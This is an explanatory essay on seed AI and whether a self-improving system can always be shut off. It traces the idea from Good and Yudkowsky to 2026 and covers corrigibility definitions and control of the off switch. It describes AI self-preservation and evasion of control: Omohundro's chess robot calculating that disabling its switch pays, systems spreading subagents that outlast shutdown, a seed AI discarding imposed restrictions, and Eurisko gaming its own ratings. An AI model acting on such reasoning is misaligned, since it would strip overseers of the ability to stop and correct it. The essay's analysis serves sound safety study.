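# Seed AI and whether a self-improving system can always be shut off

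## What a seed AI is

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence system that gains most of its ability by improving its own design, including the parts that do the improving. Its programmers write a first version, the seed, and expect later versions to take over a growing share of the work. No known system fully fits that description, though the AI companies of 2026 have moved some way towards it. People who start a powerful machine want an off switch, such as a button, a command or a cut in power, that lets authorised people stop it. AI safety researchers care about seed AI largely because a system that redesigns itself may also redesign its off switch. From about 2000 to 2016, a small group of writers tried to work out whether any off switch could keep working as such a system changed itself.

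### From Good's "explosion" to Yudkowsky's seed

The idea of a seed AI is older than the term. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British mathematician Irving John Good wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the situation. He advised giving them "the aim of serving human beings".

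Three years later he described how engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educate it, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, noted that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

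In a passage that people still quote, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

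That condition is odd because Good wanted the machine to help control itself, and such help is worth having only from a machine that is already docile. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and complained that Good had not pursued its implications. Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

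The term "seed AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who became a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He was using it by 7 September 1998, when he announced a half-finished text to a mailing list. *Coding a Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998) listed "The Art of Seed AIs" as one of the text's alternative titles. In *Re: AI*, a later mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1999) said that he had invented the term and described an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite its code and architecture. In his description, the AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses that intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or is clever enough to build nanotechnology. He added that he was not worried about a seed AI becoming a "nemesis of humanity".

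The most careful definition comes from *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), which describes a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement means that each gain makes the system better at producing the next one. Yudkowsky warned that this was not a shortcut, because self-improvement helps only when the system already has some intelligence, and human programmers would do nearly all of the improving in the early stages.

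The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, restricts the term to AIs that gain intelligence primarily through recursive self-improvement, since any sufficiently intelligent AI could improve itself somewhat. Under the combined definitions, a seed AI has a working model of its own design, can change that design, can change the parts that do the improving in a way that helps with later changes, and owes most of its ability to this process.

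### One round of self-improvement

Suppose a young seed AI stores the problems it has solved and searches them whenever it encounters a new one. A round of improvement might go as follows.

1. The system consults its model of its own design, measures where its running time goes, and finds that searching the store takes 40% of it.
2. It proposes a change: an index in place of a plain list.
3. It runs the old and new versions side by side on a thousand past queries and compares answers and speed. A more cautious design would demand a mathematical proof that the new version does the same job faster.
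4. It installs the index.
5. It starts again, as a slightly better designer.

The fifth step is central to the idea. If the index cuts the search time by nine tenths, the system saves 36% of its running time, and the same hardware does about 1.56 times as much work. Some of that work is looking for the next change. A later round might alter the routine that proposes changes so that a larger share of its proposals are good.

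Yudkowsky expected the early rounds of self-improvement to be modest, with the system working on small parts of itself against clear measures that the programmers supplied. He described several stages of understanding, starting with the optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they compute. Such a compiler can make itself faster by running on its own code, but the faster version finds no further improvements because it uses the same fixed routines. A system at the next stage understands what a piece of code is for and can recognise that two differently written components do the same job. A more advanced system can invent an algorithm and test whether it makes the system's thinking more useful. A system at the highest stage has a concept of intelligence as a whole and can trace how that concept relates to its own source code.

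This differs from what AI researchers ordinarily call learning. A chess program that learns from its games gets better at chess, but its learning rule stays as the programmers wrote it. Yudkowsky called such processes weakly self-improving, meaning that an improver of constant power works on a growing store of material. His main example is human culture, in which knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire and the growth looks explosive, but the brains doing the work have hardly changed. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains make the improver itself more powerful.

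In an exchange with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, Yudkowsky (2002) argued in *Re: Seed AI milestones* that the human brain is not strongly self-improving, because its low-level learning machinery stays fixed even when people learn new ways of learning. A brain would count as strongly self-improving if it could insert new neurotransmitters into itself or replace its neurons with something else. A message in the 1998 mailing-list thread *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* drew the same distinction, describing evolution improving humans as B optimising A and a seed AI as C optimising C.

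Recursive self-improvement can produce exponential growth, but it doesn't have to. Suppose a system starts with an ability of 100. If a fixed improver adds 10 each round, the system reaches 300 after twenty rounds. If each round instead adds a tenth of the system's current ability, it reaches about 673. But if the easy improvements come first and each round yields half the gain of the one before (10, then 5, then 2.5), the system never passes 120, even though each gain helps with the next. The Alignment Forum entry implies that exponential growth follows from recursion, but the third case is a counterexample. Yudkowsky was more careful in 2002, when he said that analogies with human progress guarantee neither an exponential minimum early on nor an exponential maximum later.

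### Better by what measure?

The testing step needs a standard for what counts as better. In the 1998 mailing-list thread *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, a contributor asked what "better" means if a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one still. It cannot mean only skill at designing the next machine, because then the series of machines would achieve nothing. Yudkowsky had already acknowledged that measuring a system's efficiency at self-enhancement "leads to circular logic". The reply in the thread was that a seed AI redesigns portions of itself and does not design new AIs. This partly helps, because one can measure from outside how well a portion such as the memory search does its job, but it leaves open what the whole system is for.

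In decision theory, a utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the system prefers it. Since a system seldom knows which outcome an action will bring, it compares actions by their expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely the system thinks the action is to bring each outcome.

Take a seed AI that runs a parcel depot, with a utility function that simply counts the parcels delivered by evening. With its present route planner it will certainly deliver 90. It could rewrite the planner. It puts the chance that the new one works at 80%, in which case 120 parcels go out, and the chance of a bug at 20%, in which case only 40 do. The expected utility of rewriting is

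0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 40 = 104,

which beats 90, so the system rewrites itself. The version that runs the next morning is its successor: a later version of the system that the system itself has made by changing its design. If the depot system also launches a separate program to watch the traffic and report delays, that program is a subagent, a second system that the first one builds or sets to work on its goals.

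Few working programs contain an explicit table of utilities, but theorists use the utility function to model any system that pursues its goals consistently. In this model, anything the programmers left out of the function has no effect on the system's choice unless it affects something they included. With these numbers, the depot system gives no weight to whether the new planner is harder for people to understand.

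### Which systems come close

The best-known early candidate for a seed AI is Eurisko, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat built as the successor to his earlier program AM. Eurisko worked by heuristics, or rules of thumb, and its heuristics could modify heuristics. It therefore changed some of the parts that improved it, which makes it much closer to a seed AI than a chess program is. It also ran into the problem of measuring improvement. One of its rules earned a high rating by taking credit for other rules' discoveries, which the program counted as an improvement even though nothing had improved.

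Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, says that AM and Eurisko came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, but that both "ran out of steam" after a promising start. According to Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis*, Eurisko could not program new domains for itself. It could tune its rules but did not understand its own architecture well enough to write a new kind of ability. It was therefore self-modifying and, briefly and to a small degree, recursive, but it lacked self-understanding. The quality of its results is still hard to judge. Yudkowsky noted in 2002 that they were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated, and that Lenat's source code was not open to others.

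Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, at the other extreme, is a mathematical specification for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site with close ties to Yudkowsky's work, describes it as a rigorous specification of a seed AI. It meets every part of the definition on paper, but a specification is weak evidence about what engineers can build.

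The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 also rewrites itself, but it doesn't require a proof that each change is an improvement. It is a coding agent, a program that uses a large language model to write and edit software, including its own code. It keeps a collection of variants, scores them on programming benchmarks, and builds new variants from the ones it has kept. Its scores rose as it did this. The process is partly recursive because the benchmarks measure coding skill, which the agent also uses to produce the next variant. But the agent rewrites only its tools and working methods, not the underlying language model, which supplies most of its ability. It therefore fails the requirement that self-improvement be the main source of its ability, since most of that ability comes from the work of the model's developers.

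Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out its position in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The account uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet". It also says that such a system is not inevitable but could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes the account's description of this in practice, in which each version of Claude builds the next with no human involved.

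Fortune (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and that the company's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. These figures come from Anthropic itself, which Fortune noted was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

Eight times the code is also not eight times the progress. The Decoder, a news site on AI, reported that people's review of the code had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, and connected this with Amdahl's law. The law says that if a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes

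1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. If writing code had been half of the work of AI research, and went eight times faster, the research as a whole would go about 1.8 times faster. Even with instant code the figure could not pass 2 until something sped up the other half. The one-half is only an illustration, but the shape of the result holds for any fraction.

Yudkowsky's 2002 paper includes a scale that applies to this situation. At one stage, the AI has taken over a significant portion of the programmers' work, but overall progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. At a later stage, the AI and the programmers make roughly the same kind of improvement, but the programmers are better at it. Anthropic in 2026 seems to be at the earlier stage. According to The Decoder, Anthropic places itself on a path where efficiency keeps rising and people keep control of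 the direction.

Claude can modify code that goes into making the next Claude, and a better Claude presumably writes better code of that kind, so the process is recursive in a sense. But the self-improving system is Anthropic with Claude inside it, and the loop halts if the staff stop reviewing, approving and paying for computers. Anthropic also trains a new model instead of having the existing one edit itself, which is closer to Good's picture of a machine that designs its replacement than to the 1998 picture of a program that redesigns portions of itself. This distinction makes little difference to the shutdown question, because either way people face a system that an earlier system helped to design.

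The Alignment Forum entry said that self-improvement would be harder for architectures not designed for it, such as neural networks. That may still be true of a network working on its own internals, but the entry did not account for neural networks that write most of a laboratory's software.

### Whether the improvement could go on without limit

By the early 2000s, every program meant to improve itself had levelled off, and many researchers concluded that all such programs would. They called the belief that a program could keep improving itself the bootstrap fallacy. John Storrs Hall, an American computer scientist, set out the case for and against it in 2007. He first pointed out that people might be able to build an AI as intelligent as themselves, and that AI might be able to build another at the same level, without either being able to build anything more intelligent.

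Hall reports three arguments against unbounded improvement. The first is that many animals learn, but chimpanzees will never build a chimpanzee-level AI however long they work at it, and humans too may have a ceiling that they cannot see. The second is based on the record of AM, Eurisko and the attempts at programs that write programs. The third, which is more theoretical, is that a learning system needs some built-in bias about what sort of pattern to expect. A stronger bias makes the system learn faster, but it also narrows what the system can learn and makes it more likely to get stuck on a solution that is only locally the best.

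Hall still concluded that self-improvement need not stall. He pointed out that evolution faced the same difficulty as AM, since a more complex structure has more possible changes to search through, yet evolution continued past single-celled life. He found the scientific community the most compelling example. Individual scientists get stuck, grow old and die, but science as a whole occasionally replaces its assumptions and shows no upper bound on what it can learn. Anyone who can build a machine of human-level intelligence can build a community of them.

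His remaining doubts were practical. Unlimited feedback would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and he expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That forecast was reasonable in 2007, when automatic programming was one of the weakest parts of the field, but it now looks wrong, since AI writes much of Anthropic's code.

In an earlier round of the same argument, in 1998, the philosopher Max More accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would lead immediately to something drastically more intelligent. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman (Re: Max More)*, called this the best objection raised and answered it with three quantities: the computing power available, the efficiency with which the system turns that power into intelligence, and the intelligence that results. Greater intelligence lets the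 system optimise its own code, which raises efficiency, which raises intelligence again. The loop can stall if either computing power or the returns on optimisation run short. He guessed that there would be a stall followed by a sharp jump, and allowed that a seed AI might stay at the human level for up to ten years. A contributor to *Re: Human AI to superhuman* asked why anyone should expect a long run of easy improvements, when economies and societies also get better at modifying themselves but have had no such run. The reply cited the rise of early modern humans, which is only one example, and the improvement there came from evolution rather than self-modification.

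The evidence does not show that improvement would go on without limit. It would be unwise to rest a case about shutdown on that assumption, and the case does not need it. Hall calculated that ten years after the arrival of a human-level AI that never improved itself, the same software on hardware of the same cost would run 1,000 times as fast. It could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a human lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. The factor of 1,000 assumes that computing power doubles every year. If it doubled every eighteen months, the rate Yudkowsky used, the factor would be about 100, and the lifetime's output would still take well under a year.

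The level at which a system stops improving matters more for the off switch than whether it stops at all. A system that stopped at the level of an optimising compiler would give its operators no trouble, but one that stopped at the level of a competent human programmer could understand how its own switch works, because competent human programmers build such switches.

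## What shutting it off means, and why it should stay possible

Shutting down a desktop computer is easy to define because cutting the power stops everything it was doing. A seed AI may run on many machines at once and have other programs (subagents) working for it, so cutting the power to one building may stop very little. A system has shut down if, when an authorised person gives the order, it stops acting on its goals, its subagents stop too, and all of them stay stopped and undamaged until authorised people restart them. The order has to take effect soon enough to matter, and stopping must not itself do harm, so a system that is flying an aircraft has to land it first.

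Most of that definition responds to difficulties that Tim Tyler, an independent writer, worked through in *Stopping Superintelligence*. He asked whether engineers could build a superintelligent machine that suspends its activities at a set time or on request. Assuming they could give it any utility function they chose, he concluded that the problem was reasonably tractable. His conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, but his list of difficulties is valid without it.

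### What has to stop, and what counts as off

Suppose the seed AI that runs the parcel depot has launched its traffic program, rented computers abroad and hired a courier firm for the busy season. If its operators switch off the computers in the depot, the traffic program will keep reporting and the couriers will keep delivering. Tyler pictured people turning off a machine and then facing an army of its minions and hired help, all still working on the original task. This situation may arise even if the machine didn't plan it as a defence, because subcontracting makes a system more powerful, and a system that is good at its job will probably do a lot of it. A system that predicts people will switch it off has a further reason to spread its work around, so that no single site is critical.

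Tyler's remedy treats the two kinds of helper differently. Machines the system built count as parts of its body, and it must make sure they shut off when it does. Outside contractors have other customers, so the system must keep track of them and tell them to stop working on its behalf. This requires an up-to-date list of everything the system has set going. If only the system can read the list, the operators depend on its honesty just when they have most reason to doubt it, so they would want their own copy.

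The obvious rule for the off state, that the machine must take no positive action after a certain date, has two problems. "Positive action" is hard to define. Worse, as Tyler saw, a machine that follows the rule strictly may destroy itself to make sure it stays off, in his example with a nuclear bomb. Even if the self-destruction harmed nothing else, it would leave nothing to inspect, repair or reuse, which is why the definition above requires the system to stay undamaged.

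Another question is whether the system should care what happens after it stops. Suppose the operators will stop the depot system on Friday evening and run the depot by hand the following week. The system can service the vans this week and deliver 500 parcels, or skip the servicing and deliver 600. If it skips the servicing, vans will break down and the staff will deliver only 200 parcels the following week instead of 500.

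- If the utility function counts parcels only up to Friday, skipping the service wins by 600 to 500. The breakdowns cost the system nothing.
- If the function counts the second week too, servicing the vans wins by 1,000 to 800. But now the system can do better still by booking an outside firm, before Friday, to deliver another 250 parcels in the second week. It has found a way to carry on working after people have stopped it.

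Tyler's own example is a machine that values nothing after 2100, so it has no reason to care where its waste ends up after that. He noted that the dilemma arises only if the machine has some idea of when it will stop. If its operators can stop it whenever they choose, it may have no fixed date to push problems beyond, though it could still give less weight to a future in which it doubts it will be running.

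He proposed putting the system into a quiet state before anyone cuts the power. There, the system's utility depends on *not* taking the actions that used to earn it utility. The depot system would score well only if no parcels moved on its instructions, so it would have a reason to call off the couriers and stop the traffic program. The operators would cut the power once nothing was moving.

This deals well with forgotten subagents, but it needs a time limit. A system that scores for every quiet hour, without end, again has a reason to make the quiet permanent, perhaps by wrecking the depot. The quiet state also depends on a correctly written utility function, and a faulty one is one of the main reasons for wanting to stop a system. Tyler accepted that some risk would remain. He advised stopping and inspecting such machines regularly, but expected people to be reluctant because the machines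 would be so useful.

### Three definitions

AI safety researchers took the word "corrigible" from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which applies it to an AI system that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, released the paper in October 2014. MIRI called corrigibility a new problem area in research on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for AI that benefits people and does not harm them (*New paper*, 2014).

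In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad breaks the idea into four conditions and compares it with Elliott Thornley's narrower 2024 definition and with a definition of his own.

| | Soares and colleagues | Thornley | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Tolerates or assists programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off | Shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button | Shuts down on request in circumstances *C* |
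| Influence on the order | Does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers | Does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button | Does not try to prevent requests in circumstances *C* |
| Safety equipment | Tends to repair it if it breaks | No condition | No condition |
| Later versions | Preserves programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it evolves | No condition | No condition |
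| Ordinary work | No condition | Otherwise pursues goals competently | Otherwise pursues goals competently |

A system is shutdownable if it meets Thornley's first two conditions: it stops when told to, and it does not try to prevent or cause an order to stop. A corrigible system is shutdownable and also honest with its operators, willing to let them alter it, and careful to keep these traits in its successors and subagents. The difference matters for a seed AI because a shutdownable first version could, without ever disobeying an order, build a successor that nobody can stop.

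Thornley requires the system to be competent, which rules out trivial solutions such as a machine that is safe to switch off because it never does anything. He also bars the system from causing the shutdown order, because one that scores better when off than when on might press its own shutdown button or misbehave until somebody presses it.

Thorstad drops the ban on actions meant to bring about a shutdown order. He does not assume that it is bad for a system to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. Few people would want a depot system to keep quiet about a gas leak because the news might lead someone to switch it off. Read carefully, though, the ban allows this warning, because a system can report the leak simply because the report is true. Applying the distinction requires knowing why the system acted, which people may find hard to check from outside.

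Thorstad's other change is to limit the requirement to stated circumstances, *C*. He is mainly interested in arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, so *C* covers the situations in which the system's actions would lead to one. On this version, a system may resist shutdown during a harmless task and still pass. That makes the problem easier to state and perhaps easier to solve, but somebody has to recognise the circumstances. A system with a mistaken picture of the world may wrongly judge its actions harmless, and its designers cannot list every dangerous case in advance. To be confident that it would stop in the dangerous cases, they would probably have to build it to stop in many harmless ones too.

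The word "always" is also ambiguous. It could mean at any time, including halfway through a rewrite. It could mean that the shutoff works on every successor and subagent. It could also mean in every circumstance, even when the system has good evidence that the order is a mistake. A system can meet one of these demands and fail another. For example, a depot system might obey the switch at any hour but then install a planner that no longer reads the stop signal. Another might pass the switch down through a hundred versions, each of which ignores it during the Christmas rush.

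Of the three definitions, only the one from Soares and colleagues explicitly covers successors. Thornley's makes no exceptions for circumstances, while Thorstad deliberately does not require shutdown to be possible in "every circumstance."

### The case for a switch that lasts

The idea of controlling thinking machines by cutting their power is older than the field of AI. In a BBC radio talk in 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing said people might keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, though he thought humanity would still feel humbled. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *Science* in 1960 that if people start a machine that acts too fast for them to interfere, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Five years later, Good stated his condition that the machine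 be docile.

Wiener's warning leaves two ways to be safe. People can get the purpose right before they start the machine, or they can keep the ability to interfere. The case for a lasting switch is that nobody should rely entirely on getting the purpose right. Pieced together from several writers, it runs like this:

1. The goals that programmers give the first version will probably contain errors.
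2. Some of those errors will show only when the system is in operation.
3. Correcting an error requires stopping the system.
4. Self-improvement makes a missed error costlier.
5. So people should be able to stop the system at every stage.

Yudkowsky (2004) argues for the first premise in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* by treating what people value as a sum of many components, say *U*₁ to *U*₂₄₅. Programmers who write ten moral principles into a machine supply rough copies of ten components, *V*₁ to *V*₁₀. The copies will be slightly wrong, but the larger error is that the other 235 components are missing. A system that maximises the ten will sacrifice any amount of the rest for a small gain. It could, for instance, keep people safe by taking away their liberty. Yudkowsky wrote that if he dared to set down ten inalienable rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

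Thorstad points out that current AI systems learn to represent features of situations, such as theft, rather than work from ten written principles, and that they apply what they learn to cases that were not in their training data. This should make gaps like *U*₁₁ smaller than Yudkowsky feared. It does not make errors unlikely, and Thorstad accepts that the systems perform imperfectly in unfamiliar cases.

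The second premise is stronger for a seed AI than for ordinary software. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI whose programmers train it to make people smile. While it can only tell jokes, its goal looks harmless. Once it can manufacture things at will, it may cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces because they satisfy the goal better than people do. The error was there from the beginning, but no test of the joke-telling version would have revealed it, because that version had no way to act on it.

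In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) warned that an AI that handles the problems its builders expected may still fail on problems they did not expect. He suggested testing it under deliberate handicaps, with false information, bugs in its code and half its mind shut down. Such tests would catch some errors earlier, but they would test only the present version, and a successor may have options that this version lacks.

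The argument needs only the premise that correcting a system sometimes requires stopping it, and the claim that it always does is too strong. Engineers patch running software every day, and Yudkowsky described a cycle in which programmers watch a working AI, compare its idea of good behaviour with their own and adjust it. This works as long as the programmers can adjust the system before it does harm and the system accepts the adjustment. Otherwise, they have to stop it first. Tyler valued stopping for much this reason, since people who can stop a misbehaving machine can probably reprogram it and start it again.

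How much self-improvement adds to the harm from an unnoticed error depends on how fast the system improves. Suppose the error does one unit of harm per round for each unit of the system's ability. At a constant ability of 100, it does 2,000 units of harm over twenty rounds. If ability grows by a tenth each round, the total is about 5,700. If ability first grows by 10 but each later gain is half the one before, ability never passes 120 and the total stays below 2,400, less than 20% more than without self-improvement. These totals don't account for the error spreading, and it may be present in every successor and subagent by the time someone notices it.

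Thorstad thinks that writers on AI risk move too quickly from errors of this sort to catastrophe. He argues that a system that does not always do what people want is far from one that destroys humanity after emphatic warnings not to. That is a fair criticism of some arguments, but the case for an off switch does not depend on catastrophe, just as factories fit emergency stops to machines that could injure only one person.

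The conclusion still goes a little further than the premises. The premises support keeping the switch as long as a serious error might remain, which means "at every stage" only if people can never be confident that the goals are right. They also leave out any harm the switch itself might do.

### Safeguards by consent

In 2001 Yudkowsky took the other approach to Wiener's warning. *Creating Friendly AI* assumes that people cannot forcibly constrain an AI, and it puts the safeguard in the AI's goals. He called this assumption conservative and used a toll bridge to explain the term. Someone forecasting the bridge's income should assume half the expected traffic, but the engineer should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. Likewise, a futurist may reason that someone can always pull the plug on the first version if something goes wrong, but Yudkowsky wanted designers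 to assume that they had to get it right the first time. His argument is for designing an AI without relying on shutdown, and it doesn't show that shutdown would fail.

Yudkowsky made a stronger claim about systems that rewrite themselves: "You cannot coerce a self-modifying AI." He reasoned that an AI with access to its own source code will, as it redesigns itself, keep a feature only if its model of itself includes that feature and its goals justify keeping it. If someone replaces its sorting routine with a slower one, it will sooner or later put a fast one back. It would likewise see an externally imposed restriction that serves none of its goals as dead code or a fault. The programmers then need a second restriction to protect the first, and perhaps a third to protect the second, until every gain in the AI's intelligence becomes a threat to them. Yudkowsky called this the Adversarial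 Swamp.

He blamed it on what he called the adversarial attitude, the habit of treating an AI as a resentful human waiting to rebel. When readers asked how to keep a self-modifying AI from changing its goals, he replied, "You don't!" He thought the task was to build an AI that regards bad changes as bad. He wrote that Gandhi was free to become evil but did not, because Gandhi cared about people and the change would have hurt them.

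Yudkowsky still allowed for off switches. He thought that programmers could install safeguards with the AI's consent, and that a sound AI would give it. He called this agreement "unity of will". A young AI asked to assess another new and untested AI should recommend precautions. Since he expected an AI to have no built-in bias in its own favour, it should recommend the same precautions for itself.

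A small calculation shows why. Suppose an AI achieves 100 units of good if its goals are sound and does 1,000 units of harm if they have gone wrong, and it puts the chance of the latter at 5%. A switch costs a sound AI one unit and stops a faulty one before it does anything. Without the switch the expected result is

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45,

and with the switch it is 0.95 × 99, or about 94. The AI should want the switch, and should want one that its future self cannot disable, because the future self may be the faulty one. Yudkowsky's own example was a flight recorder, which copies the AI's thoughts to storage that the AI cannot tamper with.

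The calculation works only if the AI's present goals count the 1,000 units as harm. The AI's consent can therefore protect people from later corruption, from bugs, and from errors in its goals that don't affect its willingness to cooperate. It gives no protection if that willingness is missing or mistaken. Yudkowsky made the same point when he said "you've already lost" if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly.

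Later work on corrigibility still relies on the system's cooperation but requires less of it. MIRI's research proposal *Corrigibility in AI systems* accepts that people may be unable to shut down a highly advanced system without its help. But a corrigible system need not share all of its operators' values. It needs only to have no incentive to manipulate, resist or deceive them. This is less demanding than Friendliness and leaves room for errors elsewhere, which makes it a better answer to the first premise than an AI that must be good before anyone can stop it. However, Soares and colleagues examined several utility functions designed to make a system corrigible, found that none met all their requirements, and described the problem as "wide-open".

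### Who holds the switch

An off switch gives power to whoever controls it. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, the American computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2003) complained that the Singularity Institute had left politics out. Yudkowsky had written that he expected any regulations Congress adopted to be completely unworkable, and had trusted the brightest researchers to handle the problem. Hibbard replied that researchers would not be the ones deciding, because the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, not on the five-thousand-dollar machines on researchers' desks. He argued that the owners of those computers would give the AIs their own values. Corporations would build in the pursuit of profit, and governments the pursuit of political and military power.

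The institute's guidelines told designers to respect the "programmers' intentions" and to let the AI correct what was "mistaken", but he noticed that they set no rigorous standards for either term, so a wealthy organisation could define both to suit itself. He wanted a public movement strong enough to force regulation, with a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules. His forecast about ownership has held up well, since a few large companies now build the most capable systems.

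Hibbard was writing about values, but his complaint applies more strongly to corrigibility. Nayebi (2026) calls corrigibility a more "universally neutral" target because it does not require anyone to specify all of human value. Corrigibility is neutral between values but not between people, because a corrigible system cooperates with its authorised operators even if they are corrupt.

Anyone who can shut off a system can deprive others of its benefits, or threaten to, which is serious if a city depends on it. If that person can also alter the system and restart it, they can use it for any purpose. Tyler values the switch because it lets people reprogram the machine, but that same ability makes the switch dangerous if the wrong people control it.

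Operators could make stopping easy and altering hard. For example, five people could hold keys, with any one able to stop the system and four needed to change and restart it. If each has a 1% chance of acting in bad faith in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one could stop it maliciously is about 5%. The chance that four or more would abuse the power to alter it is about one in 20 million. The assumption of independence is weak if all five work for one company, because their employer can give them all the same instruction, which was Hibbard's original worry.

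Misuse therefore belongs in the argument for a lasting switch as a cost. Keeping the switch is worthwhile while

*p* × *s* × *L* > *m* × *M*,

where *p* is the chance that a serious error remains, *s* the chance that people notice it and stop the system in time, and *L* the loss they avoid by doing so. On the other side, *m* is the chance that someone misuses the switch and *M* is the damage that follows. Take *p* as 2%, *s* as 50% and *L* as 1,000, against *m* as 5% and *M* as 100. The switch is then worth 10 and costs 5. If years of checking bring *p* down to half of one percent, it is worth only 2.5, and people would do better to give it up. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones. Self-improvement does not settle the balance either, since a more capable system raises both the loss from an error and the damage from misuse.

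Yudkowsky's 2004 plan, coherent extrapolated volition, includes an off switch that people eventually give up. The AI works out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had matured further together, and acts where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He held that programmers who adjusted the running process to suit themselves would be taking over the world, but that they could always refuse to go on.

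They might leave that decision to a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and return a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. Yudkowsky deliberately kept this influence small. If the answer was no, the programmers could try a different starting point, but he thought they should have about three tries at most. Choosing among three outcomes amounts to about 1.6 bits of influence (the base-2 logarithm of 3). Choosing among sixteen would amount to 4 bits, and the programmers would then be picking the future they liked.

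The Judge only has to approve or veto, but the decision is hard. Yudkowsky compared it to showing the America of 2000 to someone from 1800, who might be horrified by changes that later generations regard as clear moral progress. A narrow-minded Judge would veto a good future. Yudkowsky was not sure a Last Judge would be necessary, and expected a fuller theory to determine what verification was enough.

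Once the Judge has said yes, the programmers set the AI irrevocably in motion and have no further special role. Nobody holds the switch for long, which limits its misuse. But the Judge sees a forecast made by the system under judgement, so an error that appears only in operation can go unnoticed. In Yudkowsky's design, a young AI that found humanity's wishes too confused to extrapolate would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way. A working AI would replace itself or shut down if the extrapolated wishes were against it. But if the extrapolation were wrong in a way the Judge had missed, the system would have no reason to use these safeguards, and nobody else could still shut it off.

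## Why a goal-directed system would resist being shut off

Most machines, even dangerous ones like a faulty lawnmower, do nothing to stop people from turning them off. In a 2008 talk to the World Transhumanist Association, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a machine with goals would resist, even if nobody had given it any wish to go on existing. He posted the transcript the next year, on the same page as *Creating a Cooperative Future* (Omohundro, 2009).

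### The chess robot

Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to play good games of chess. It can't play once it is unplugged, so its utility function gives a low score to any future in which it is off, and it will do what it can to avoid being unplugged. Staying on is an instrumental goal, meaning one the robot pursues only because it helps with another goal. By the same reasoning, Omohundro expected the robot to break into other machines for their computing power and to copy itself without regard for the harm, unless its designers had built in something to prevent it.

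Suppose that finishing a tournament is worth 10 to the robot, that there is an even chance of somebody switching it off first, and that disabling the switch would cost it 1 in lost practice. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is

0.5 × 10 = 5.

If it disables the switch it will certainly finish, and its expected utility is

10 − 1 = 9.

The system disables the switch, although neither line contains a term for survival. It would do the same if the chance of a shutdown were only 11%, because disabling the switch is the better choice whenever that chance, multiplied by the value of the task, is greater than the value lost by disabling it.

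These figures hold only if the attempt is certain to succeed. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability *s*, and that operators who catch the robot switch it off at once. The attempt is then worth 10*s* − 1, which beats 5 only if *s* is above 0.6. A clumsy robot with a 50% chance of success leaves the switch alone, while a skilful one with the same goal and a 90% chance disables it. An early version of a seed AI might therefore pass every shutdown test because it is too weak to gain anything by resisting, so its good record would be poor evidence of how its successors would behave.

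Omohundro thought that forbidding self-improvement would not help much, because a goal-driven system treats an impediment as another problem to solve. If designers keep the robot from editing its own code, it can build an assistant that runs better code and ask the assistant for advice.

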